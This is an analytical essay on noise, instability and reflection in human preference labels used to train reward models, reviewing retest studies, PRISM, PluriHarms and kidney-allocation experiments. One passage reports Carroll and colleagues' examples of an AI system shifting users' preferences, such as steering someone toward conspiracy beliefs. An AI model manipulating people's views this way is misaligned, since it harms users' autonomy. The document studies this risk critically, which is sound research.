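*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details, includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had received details about the participant's life for only one of the answers. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

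| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

An agreement of 68% gives an error rate of 20%. However, answering "about the same" the second time seems to have counted as disagreeing, so not all of these changes were reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Still, one would expect such a gap, and it gives some support to training methods that count strong preferences more heavily. The researchers went further and dropped slight preferences when training and testing their own reward model.

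That model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a retest compares two noisy labels, while an accuracy test compares a prediction with only one. The model may therefore have more left to learn than the comparison suggests. If people are equally likely to slip on every pair, a repeat agreement of 73.9% means an error rate of about 15%, so a model that always predicted people's settled preferences would be right about 85% of the time. That limit falls to 73.9% only if people choose at random on about half the pairs and never slip on the rest. The true limit is probably somewhere between these figures, but ten people are too few to narrow it down.

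### Answers without a settled opinion

On the coin-toss items, the annotator has no settled answer, so "error" is the wrong word. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this problem to 1964 work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many of the answers apparently reflected no real opinion. People may give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

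With a constructed preference, people weigh real considerations, but different ones come to mind on different occasions, so their choice can change with the wording. In a classic example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories:

| Category | What is behind the label | Suggested treatment |
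|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misunderstanding of the task or the scale, or inattention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Train on it |

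They treat the categories as regions of a spectrum, from labels that contain no information about a person's values to labels that contain a lot. A constructed preference can still be useful. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, a Bradley-Terry model scores A 1.1 higher than B, and they accept that training on such a weak preference is defensible. But the model would learn the same difference if the person's choice depended only on the wording and three-quarters of the cases happened to use the wording that favours A.

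They propose four tests:

- **Temporal consistency:** she judges the same item again later. Failure suggests a non-attitude.
- **Framing consistency:** she judges the same item in different words. Failure suggests a constructed preference.
- **Order consistency:** she judges the same two answers in the opposite order. Failure suggests that she is anchoring on one position or doing the minimum.
- **Cross-item consistency:** she judges different items that involve the same value. Failure suggests that she has no coherent position, or a real one that is still unsettled.

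On a 100-point scale, they count two ratings as consistent if the scores differ by no more than about 15 points. Someone with no opinion will fail all of the tests, so the tests don't cleanly separate the causes. A failed framing test is evidence that the wording affected the ratings only if the same annotators rate consistently when the wording stays the same.

### Different scores for the same greeting

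Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets to see how common inconsistency is. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models on topics of their choice. Participants rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

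One participant rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user wrote "Hello" and the assistant replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another participant scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 once and 15 another time.

Overall, ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 19.9%. This figure is unreliable because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In most of the others, the person rated a different answer, which may have deserved a different score. An appendix to the paper also gives a rate of 54.9%, from 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference. Participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening message, so the larger set may include many pairs in which someone simply preferred one answer to another.

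The researchers then studied the 44 inconsistent pairs that had the same prompt, answer and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artifacts, the assistant had just repeated the user's message, and the same person gave it a 47 and a 1. In one of the constructed preferences, the assistant had replied neutrally when asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply got an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

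These shares describe only pairs that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' interpretation. They coded the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. If they could think of no plausible preference, they classified the case as a non-attitude. This rule made it very likely that cases with generic content, such as greetings, would be classified this way. All 18 were, and the researchers present this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They report no check of whether a second coder would have agreed.

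Some of the pairs may not show change over time either. After the first message, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and with a short prompt these could easily have been identical. If a participant gave identical answers different scores on the same screen, careless use of the slider is a more likely explanation than an unstable opinion.

This can't entirely explain the greeting, since three ratings require at least two screens. But the participant may have found the reply acceptable every time and not known where "acceptable" belongs between "Terrible" and "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a choice between acceptable and unacceptable for content like this.

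### Reactor prompts and other similar pairs

In the second dataset, people rated requests to a chatbot instead of its answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help in trafficking children.

Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Many of these differences were probably justified, because a language model had written 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same request. The researchers expected one prompt to get a higher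 rating than the other in four of the seven pairs, which supplied 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged them equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
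| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

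The last two rows look alike but show different problems. In the security pair, people's ratings moved in both directions and the averages stayed about the same, so a reward model trained on many ratings would hardly be affected. In the reactor pair, the second prompt scored 15 points lower on average, and more ratings would not remove that difference. The wording may have biased the ratings, or the prompts may not be quite equivalent, since maximising output sounds more like ordinary engineering. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

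Without exact repeats, we also can't tell how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording and how much from people's ordinary inconsistency in using the slider. In a follow-up survey, about 13% of participants rated reworded prompts inconsistently, but the survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts.

### Whether steadier annotators are stricter

The paper's most alarming claim is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

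inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random

The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

This ratio doesn't measure consistency in the usual sense, because different prompts within a theme often deserve different ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones can get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 95. In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio's variance between themes (0.036) was more than four times its variance between annotators (0.008), as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

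The scale's upper limit could also produce this result. Suppose a lenient annotator rates the five prompts in a theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and rates five milder prompts outside it 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Her ratio is 0.38. A stricter annotator ranks the prompts in the same order and would rate each one 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100. Her ratings in the theme are therefore 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and her ratio is only 0.17, so she looks twice as consistent only because she is stricter.

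Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't fix this if they rate the prompts in the themes closer to 100 than the rest. Otherwise, the limit reduces both variances and the ratio changes little. The paper reports no test of this explanation. Researchers could test it by leaving out themes that an annotator rates close to 100, or by using exact repeats to measure consistency.

The paper also states that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published figure appears to be the sum of these two percentages.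 The filter also removed half of the annotators, not just the worst few, and verdicts flip easily in PluriHarms because it contains far more borderline prompts than most datasets.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. Developers who filtered by this ratio might mainly be choosing strict annotators over lenient ones. The paper's examples show that some people give very different scores to the same thing, but the paper doesn't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does.

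Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. If the same is true of ordinary repeat agreement, developers can't use these characteristics to recruit consistent annotators, and can only find out how consistent an annotator is by giving her repeated items.

### Consistent mistakes

Repeat tests won't reveal that a labeler consistently misreads a word such as "helpful". If all the labelers share the misreading, agreement between them will also be high, so developers need other checks to find it.

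The most direct check is a cognitive interview, in which an annotator explains in her own words what the question means and talks through a few of her choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators.

Interviews are slow, so developers can use differential item functioning analysis to choose which items to ask about. They can compare how two groups rate an item after matching annotators by their ratings on the other items. Suppose that among matched annotators, 75% of nurses and 45% of software engineers call the warm answer about sertraline helpful. A gap like this shows that the item works differently for the two groups, but developers need interviews to find out why.

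In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues similarly found that race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each slightly changed how heavily annotators weighted harm to children. They interpret such differences as systematic disagreement tied to people's identities and outlooks. That may be right, but they asked annotators to rate by their own values and judgment, so the ratings alone can't rule out that annotators interpreted "harmful" differently.

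Comparing groups can't reveal a mistake that all the groups share. In the emissions experiment, most annotators misapplied the same rules, and the researchers discovered this only because they had expert labels. A few dozen items labelled by an expert are therefore worth including even when developers can't afford expert labels for the whole dataset.

### A plan for repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels costs $250. They also suggest rewording 10% to 15% of items in important datasets. The plan below adapts their advice to 50 annotators who each judge 400 comparisons, though the exact shares are a matter of judgment.

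| Second showing | Share of items | What changes | Items per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 5% | Nothing | 20 |
| Rewording | 5% | The question or the user's message | 20 |
| Swapped order | 5% | The positions of the two answers | 20 |

Each annotator sees all 60 items again after about a week, mixed with new ones. The researchers set a minimum of 20 other items between the two showings, preferably with the second in a different session, but someone could easily remember a striking case for longer than that. A longer delay gives memory more time to fade, but it also gives people more time to change their minds, and a single repeat can't distinguish a changed mind from a slip. To check for memory effects, developers can show a few extra items again on the same day. If agreement on these is much higher than after a week, memory is probably inflating the same-day agreement.

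Two people should independently confirm that each rewording keeps the meaning. The researchers point out that "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions. They accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is more doubtful because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

The exact repeats provide the baseline for the other two tests. Suppose annotators agree with themselves on 82% of exact repeats, 78% of reworded items and 70% of swapped pairs. With 1,000 items of each kind, the 4-point drop for rewording is about twice its standard error, so the wording probably matters a little. The drop for swapping is much larger, at 12 points. If annotators go by position on some pairs and by content on the rest, and pick the answer they didn't intend 10% of the time in both cases, they are going by position on about 19% of pairs.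 Randomising the order would keep this from favouring either answer, but nearly a fifth of the labels would still give no information about which answer is better.

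## Telling a change of mind from noise across repeated sessions

When an annotator answers a repeated item differently, developers can see that her answer changed but not why. Suppose she has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. On Monday she picks the one who has waited nine years, and on Friday she picks the other, who would gain more years of life. She may have misread a number on one of those days. She may have decided that years of life matter more than she first thought. Or she may have stopped comparing all the details and adopted a simpler rule of picking whoever would gain more years.

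The right training label depends on which of these happened. If she made an error, neither answer deserves more trust, and the developers should ask her again. If she has a new view, they should probably use Friday's answer. If she simplified her rule, Monday's answer is better if she did so because she was bored, and Friday's is better if she had worked out what matters to her. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, add that she may be indifferent between the patients, in which case she can pick either one without changing her mind.

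Developers might expect this to be a small problem for moral questions. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) observes that laypeople seem to expect moral judgments, unlike tastes, to be stable.

### Repeats within a session and between sessions

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have a method for separating errors from changed preferences. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) shows people each choice twice within a session, far apart, and again in later sessions. He assumes that a person's real preference stays the same during a session, so any reversal within a session is an error. More reversals between sessions than within them suggest that the preference has changed.

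In his example, someone makes the same choice twice in each of 20 sessions. She picks A both times in the first 8 sessions and B both times in the other 12, so she never contradicts herself within a session. Her overall rate of 60% for B could look like wavering, but someone who chose B independently with a probability of 60% each time would contradict herself in 48% of sessions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

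If errors are independent and equally common throughout, developers can estimate the share of items on which the real preference changed:

share changed = (reversals between sessions − reversals within sessions) / (1 − 2 × reversals within sessions)

An annotator who reverses 10% of her answers within a session and 18% between sessions has changed her preference on about 10% of items. But memory can produce the same pattern, because she may repeat answers she remembers from earlier in the session. Birnbaum's second test helps a little by checking whether answers differ more between sessions that are further apart. They should if preferences shift gradually, but a constant error rate would not produce this trend.

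### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. The samples were small. They recruited 30 people for the first study and analysed the 19 who answered at least half the questions. For the second, they recruited 82 and analysed the 52 who met the same threshold.

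In the second study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, and 85.8% to 87.9% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. Misclicks are an unlikely explanation for the changes because participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

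Answers were less stable when the choice was close. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, then used those weights to score the two patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, answers tended to be more stable when the gap between the scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43).

They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and two models of different people agreed on 73.4%. For comparison, the researchers simulated someone who followed one fixed rule without mistakes. This simulated person's session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly.

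Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. It may be, but the simulated person never makes errors. A real person who followed an equally fixed rule but sometimes made errors would also have session models that agree less than 88.6% of the time. A fairer comparison would add errors to the simulation at the rate people make them within a session.

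### The larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, repeated the design with more people and fewer sessions. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, and 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. People who return for several sessions may be more conscientious than the rest, so the results could understate how often annotators change their answers.

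Each session again had 60 pairs. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

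The researchers measured the response stability of each person on each repeated pair:

response stability = times she gave her more common answer / times she saw the pair

Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 showings of a pair scores 80%. The paper's text describes this measure backwards, but its formula is clear. On average, people gave their less common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so less often on the two pairs with the fewest trade-offs.

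The measure makes people look more consistent than they are, because it counts whichever answer a person gives more often as their usual one. Over six showings, someone tossing a coin would match their usual answer 66% of the time on average, not 50%. Pure guessing would therefore produce an instability of about 34%, and an instability of 20% is more than half of that.

Model stability measures whether a person's overall way of deciding changes. The researchers fitted a logistic model to the answers from each session, then used the models from two sessions to predict the answers to 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is how often the two sets of predictions match, corrected for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

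Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. A constant rate of random error would not cause this, so some people probably changed how they decided, but the correlation is weak.

### Two people who each change 15% of their answers

An invented example shows what session models can add. Rosa and Tom judge patients who differ only in years of life gained and years of waiting, both converted to standard units. They each score a patient as

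score = life years + w × waiting time

and both start with a w of 0.5. Rosa never changes it, but she picks the wrong patient 8.2% of the time, so two of her answers to the same pair differ 15% of the time (2 × 0.082 × 0.918). Tom makes no errors, but after the second of five sessions he decides that waiting matters more, and his w rises to 1.35.

We can find the share of answers this changes by drawing each of Tom's rules as an arrow with coordinates (1, w). If the differences between patients are spread evenly in all directions, two rules disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. Here the angle is 27°, so Tom also changes 15% of his answers.

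| Measure | Rosa (random errors) | Tom (new weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ within one session | 15% | 0% |
| Answers that differ between sessions 1 and 5 | 15% | 15% |
| Response stability over all ten showings | 92% | 94% |
| Fitted w in sessions 1 and 5 | About 0.5 both times | About 0.5, then 1.35 |
| New pairs on which the models from sessions 1 and 5 disagree | About 5% | About 15% |

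Rosa and Tom have nearly the same response stability, but the models fitted to each session tell them apart. Rosa's errors largely cancel out when a model is fitted to 60 answers, while Tom's new weight affects the whole model. With chance agreement at 50%, her model stability is about 0.9 and his is 0.7.

Telling a change of mind from noise gets harder with more features. If patients differ in eight ways, developers have to estimate eight weights from 60 answers, and a rough calculation suggests that Rosa's session models would disagree on about 15% of new pairs through fitting error alone. Developers would then need to look at the pattern across all five sessions. Any two of Rosa's models should disagree by about the same amount. Tom's models from sessions 1 and 2 should agree well with each other, as should his models from sessions 3 to 5, but the early models should agree less well with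 the late ones.

### Four groups and their proposed mechanisms

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. To describe how each group decided, they estimated how much each feature contributed to a session model's predictions. They then calculated the entropy of these contributions, which is 0 if only one feature contributes and about 2.1 if all eight contribute equally.

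| Response stability | Model stability | People | What the models showed | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 147 | Few features, and fewer over time | Relying more on the most important feature |
| High | Low | 49 | More features at first, then fewer | The same, from a more complex start |
| Low | High | 55 | Many features throughout | Weighing many things with little change of rule |
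| Low | Low | 153 | The most features, with shifting importance | Reweighting features, or answering partly at random |

The labels "high" and "low" are relative, since a median split always puts about half the people on each side. Scores may also depend on attendance, because the published formula for overall model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, a person with three sessions would tend to score lower than an equally steady person with five.

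The evidence for reweighting in the last group is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that shifts in feature importance rose across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds each session's shift to the previous total, so it can never fall. Random errors also change the fitted importances between sessions, which raises the total even if nobody's preferences change. Many of these 153 people could be like Rosa, and the researchers themselves mention random answering as a possibility.

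Errors could also partly explain the first two groups. When someone answers more consistently, a fitted model assigns less spurious importance to minor features, and entropy falls. People who only made fewer mistakes with practice might therefore appear to have simplified their rule.

### How instability affects prediction

The researchers then tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. For each person, they trained a separate Bradley-Terry network, which scores each patient with a small neural network, on 80% of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model trained on pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group.

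Some of the 16 points would remain even if the model had learned everyone's views perfectly, because no model can predict random slips. So a higher error rate on people with unstable answers is not by itself a sign that the model has learned the wrong values.

A rise in error over time is better evidence of real change, since a constant rate of slips would affect early and late predictions equally. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the Bradley-Terry network's errors rose clearly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests, but the rise was small. In one of the paper's regressions, the error rate of a network trained on this group's first session was about 4 points higher on the 240th later comparison than on the 10th, compared with a rise of about 2 points for the most stable group. Growing boredom could produce the same trend if it made people slip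 more often.

### Slow answers are not always careful ones

In the larger study, people were slightly less stable on pairs they took longer to judge, so developers can't assume that slower answers are more reliable. With each person's response times scaled from 0 (fastest) to 1 (slowest), each extra 0.1 went with a drop in response stability of about 0.8 points. Boerstler and colleagues found a similar pattern. On one controversial pair, answers that matched a person's usual choice took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 13.7 seconds for answers that went against it.

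Difficulty could make answers both slower and less stable. Suppose careful annotators take 6 seconds on easy pairs and change 1% of those answers, and take 12 seconds on hard pairs and change 15%. Hasty annotators take 3 seconds on easy pairs and change 3%, and take 8 seconds on hard pairs and change 25%. Careful annotators change fewer answers on both kinds of pair, yet answers that took 8 seconds or more change ten times as often on average as the faster ones. A developer who discarded slow answers would mostly be discarding answers on hard pairs.

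Keswani and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they estimated it from a simple model of each person's choices, which can't capture everything that makes a pair hard. Slow answers also weren't a reliable sign of instability in their study, since people who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those who were unstable only in their responses.

Dropping very quick answers may not help either. When Boerstler and colleagues left out answers given in under 3 seconds, average stability only changed from 93.1% to 93.0%. If developers use response time at all, they should compare times on the same item or on items of similar difficulty.

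### Earliest, latest or averaged judgments

An annotator's earliest judgments are useful because she isn't bored yet and is probably still considering all the information. The task has also had less chance to influence her. But she may still be learning the task, and training on her first answers fixes views she may since have given up for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) calls this lock-in. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a man's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question.

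**The latest judgments** benefit from practice, and people generally want others to respect their current views. If Tom now thinks waiting matters more, a model trained on his first session will disagree with him on 15% of pairs. But something other than good reasons may have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Judged by his final views, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is a success. In a similar but milder way, annotators who spend weeks reading one assistant's answers could come to prefer its style.

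**Averaging judgments** works best when errors are random. If Rosa judges a pair in five sessions and the developers keep her majority answer, the error rate falls from 8.2% to about 0.5%, at five times the cost. Averaging works badly for Tom because he changed his mind. His new view wins the majority because he held it in three of the five sessions, but if he had changed his mind one session later, his old view would have won. A single model trained on all his answers would learn a rule he never used, with w somewhere between 0.5 and 1.35.

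A person's majority answer can also misrepresent her when her weights vary from day to day. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) warn in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that people's most common choices can't simply be read as their underlying preferences when both their preferences and their responses are noisy. Suppose an annotator gives one patient a 1-point lead for life years and the other a w-point lead for waiting time. If w is 0.8 in three sessions and 1.6 in two, she picks the first patient three times out of five, but her average w is 1.12, which favours the second.

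Developers could also keep only the pairs on which early and late answers agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a similarly cautious standard, under which an AI system may influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no AI system. They found that sometimes only a system that does nothing meets this standard. Filtering labels this way would remove the close calls, which Boerstler and colleagues describe as the most informative about where a person draws the line. In Tom's case, the developers would throw out the pairs that show how much waiting time matters to him.

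Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which version of a person to serve and found flaws in all of them, so developers have to decide which kind of mistake they would rather risk. Averaging is clearly best when an annotator's answers differ because of random error. If the annotator has changed their mind lastingly and can explain why, there is more reason to use the latest answers.

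### Why choices alone cannot settle it

According to Keswani and colleagues, some training methods give recent choices more weight and others allow for noisy labels. Developers have to decide whether they are dealing with a change of mind or noise before they can choose between them. *PEARL* (2026) tested a method for learning preferences that change, using simulated users. In one test, the preferences of 75% of the users reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed for seven. By the last round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than a greedy alternative's. The simulation shows that the method can track preferences that really change and then settle, but developers don't know in advance whether real annotators' preferences have changed in this way.

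To explain the falling entropy in the first two groups, Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on fewer features because they were mentally tired, or because repeated choices had helped them form a clearer preference. The choices would look the same either way. Ordinary tiredness seems less likely, since sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart, but boredom with the task could easily have carried over from one session to the next.

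People's descriptions of their own rules help only a little. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to name more features than their fitted models used. They may have been describing the rule they started with or features they thought ought to matter, or the models may have missed something.

Some evidence also suggests that reasons explain few of the changes people make when left to themselves. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about moral dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about moral values. The different kinds of judgment were about equally stable, and reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the changes that occurred. It is therefore risky to assume that people's later answers are better than their earlier ones.

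Developers can get more evidence by changing the working conditions or by asking the person about her answers. If boredom led her to simplify her rule, her earlier weights should return after a long break or when she judges fewer pairs at a time, whereas the new weights should remain if she has changed her mind. Developers can also ask for a short reason whenever a repeated answer changes, without saying which answer they expect, or show her both answers and ask which she stands by. A reason such as "nine years is too long to make anyone wait" makes a new view more likely than a slip, though people can invent a reason for an answer they gave by accident.

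## Testing whether judgments survive reflection

Asking an annotator the same question twice tests stability over time, which is whether she answers the same way when she has learned nothing new. Her judgment is stable under reflection if she keeps it after considering relevant facts, similar cases and arguments from both sides.

A judgment can be stable when a test is repeated but not under reflection, or the reverse. Suppose an annotator finds it acceptable to give the man answer A, which exaggerates the danger of stopping sertraline, because she believes that stopping suddenly often kills people. She might give that label every week for a year and then change it as soon as a pharmacist corrects her. Another annotator wavers between A and B until someone asks whether she would want her own doctor to frighten her with an exaggeration, and from then on she always chooses B. A repeat test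 would favour the first annotator's labels, although she would change them if she knew more.

A reflection test that gives annotators new information needs a comparison group that answers again without it, because people in the kidney studies often changed their answers with nothing added. Without that group, developers can't tell how many labels changed because of the new information. The test also doesn't show annotators how things turned out, as hindsight feedback does.

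### Reflective equilibrium

Irving and Askell hoped to aim for reflective equilibrium, an idea that began in logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1965), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that the rules of deduction and particular inferences justify each other. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they won't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. Goodman admits this looks circular but thinks agreement between the two is all the justification either needs.

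John Rawls applied the idea to morality in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, his method starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't scared or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgments, then revises the judgments or the principles until they agree.

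The annotator who settled on answer B might propose the principle that an assistant should never overstate a danger. She then considers a user who is about to mix two cleaning products. The assistant tells him the fumes will kill him, though they would probably only make him ill, and she finds this acceptable. Her judgment conflicts with the principle, so she has to change one of them. If she amends the principle to allow exaggeration when there is no time to explain, it permits this warning but still rules out exaggerating to the man with the tablets, who has time to read a full answer.

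So far she has only fitted a principle to the judgments she started with, which Rawls calls narrow reflective equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about people and society, any of which may lead her to give up her first judgments. Norman Daniels, who developed this version, objects in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (reissued online in 2010) to the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgments plus the principles that generate them. He thinks that, on this picture, nobody can justify a theory without giving the judgments a privileged status.

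Background theories can provide independent support for judgments, as long as they don't rest on those same judgments. For example, psychologists might find that frightening warnings make people stop listening. That finding would weaken the annotator's exception for emergencies, and it wouldn't depend on her views about honesty.

Nobody can consider every principle and argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone ever reaches that ideal. A practical test can therefore show only that a judgment survived certain facts, cases and arguments. Surviving them doesn't make the judgment right, since someone who starts with terrible views may end up with views that are consistent but still terrible.

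Developers also have to decide whether to keep hesitant judgments. Rawls discards them at the start. Critics reply that this can make distortions worse, for example by removing the faint attraction to equality that might have led an extremist to change his mind. In a reflection test, it makes more sense to keep hesitant judgments and record how sure people are, since these judgments may benefit most from more thought.

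### The test in steps

Annotators may have no general principles to state, so the test below asks them only about cases:

1. Each annotator judges a case, gives a short reason and says how sure she is.
2. The developers assign her at random to a reflection group or a plain-repeat group.
3. The reflection group reads a short list of facts, two or three similar cases, and an argument for each side. Half the group reads the argument for A first, and the other half reads the argument for B first. The plain-repeat group spends the same time reading about something unrelated.
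4. Everyone judges the case again.
5. A week later, everyone judges it a third time without seeing the material.
6. Anyone who changed her answer sees her first two judgments with the reasons she gave, and says which one she stands by.

For the sertraline case, the facts would cover the usual withdrawal symptoms and how doctors reduce a dose. A similar case might involve a doctor who exaggerates the risk of skipping a vaccination. The argument for A could be that a little fear will keep the man safe until his appointment. The argument for B could be that he can't make his own decision if the assistant misleads him. Someone who favours an answer should approve the argument for it, so that neither answer gets a weak defence.

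In the last step, annotators may feel that they ought to prefer their later judgment. Developers can reduce this pressure by showing the two judgments in random order without dates, and by allowing "neither" and "cannot tell" as answers. They should also ask the plain-repeat group to choose between its earlier and later judgments. If people in that group choose the later one 70% of the time, the same rate in the reflection group is little evidence that reflection made a difference.

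### An example with 200 judgments in each group

The figures in this example are invented. Each group makes 200 judgments. In the plain-repeat group, 24 (12%) change when people are asked again. In the reflection group, 52 (26%) change, so reflection accounts for about 14 of those 26 percentage points. The standard error of this estimate is about 4 points if the judgments are independent, and larger if each person makes several.

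The share of judgments on which people changed their view is slightly higher than 14%, because a slip can hide a real change as well as imitate one. If slips are equally common in both groups, the correction used earlier for repeated sessions gives

(26% − 12%) / (1 − 2 × 12%) = 18%

On this estimate, about 32 of the 52 changed answers come from a new view and the other 20 from slips.

The later repeat tests whether people keep their new views. If they do, they should give their second answer again in about 40 of the 52 cases. If the new views fade within a week, they should do so in only about 12.

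The order of the arguments provides another check. If order makes no difference, about 26 of the 52 changes, give or take 4, should go towards the side whose argument the annotator read last. Suppose 38 do. That is the expected number if 24 changes followed the order and the other 28 split evenly. Since only about 32 changes come from a new view, the order of reading would explain most of them, and the test would mainly have measured persuasion.

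| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changes are equally common in both groups | Ordinary inconsistency |
| More changes after reflection, lasting, whatever the order | The material changed people's minds |
| More changes after reflection, mostly towards the argument read last | The order persuaded them |
| More changes after reflection, gone a week later | The material had a passing influence |

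Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did in the ratings of the security prompts. If 26 judgments change from A to B and 26 from B to A, the overall split stays the same, but developers still learn that many judgments were not firmly held.

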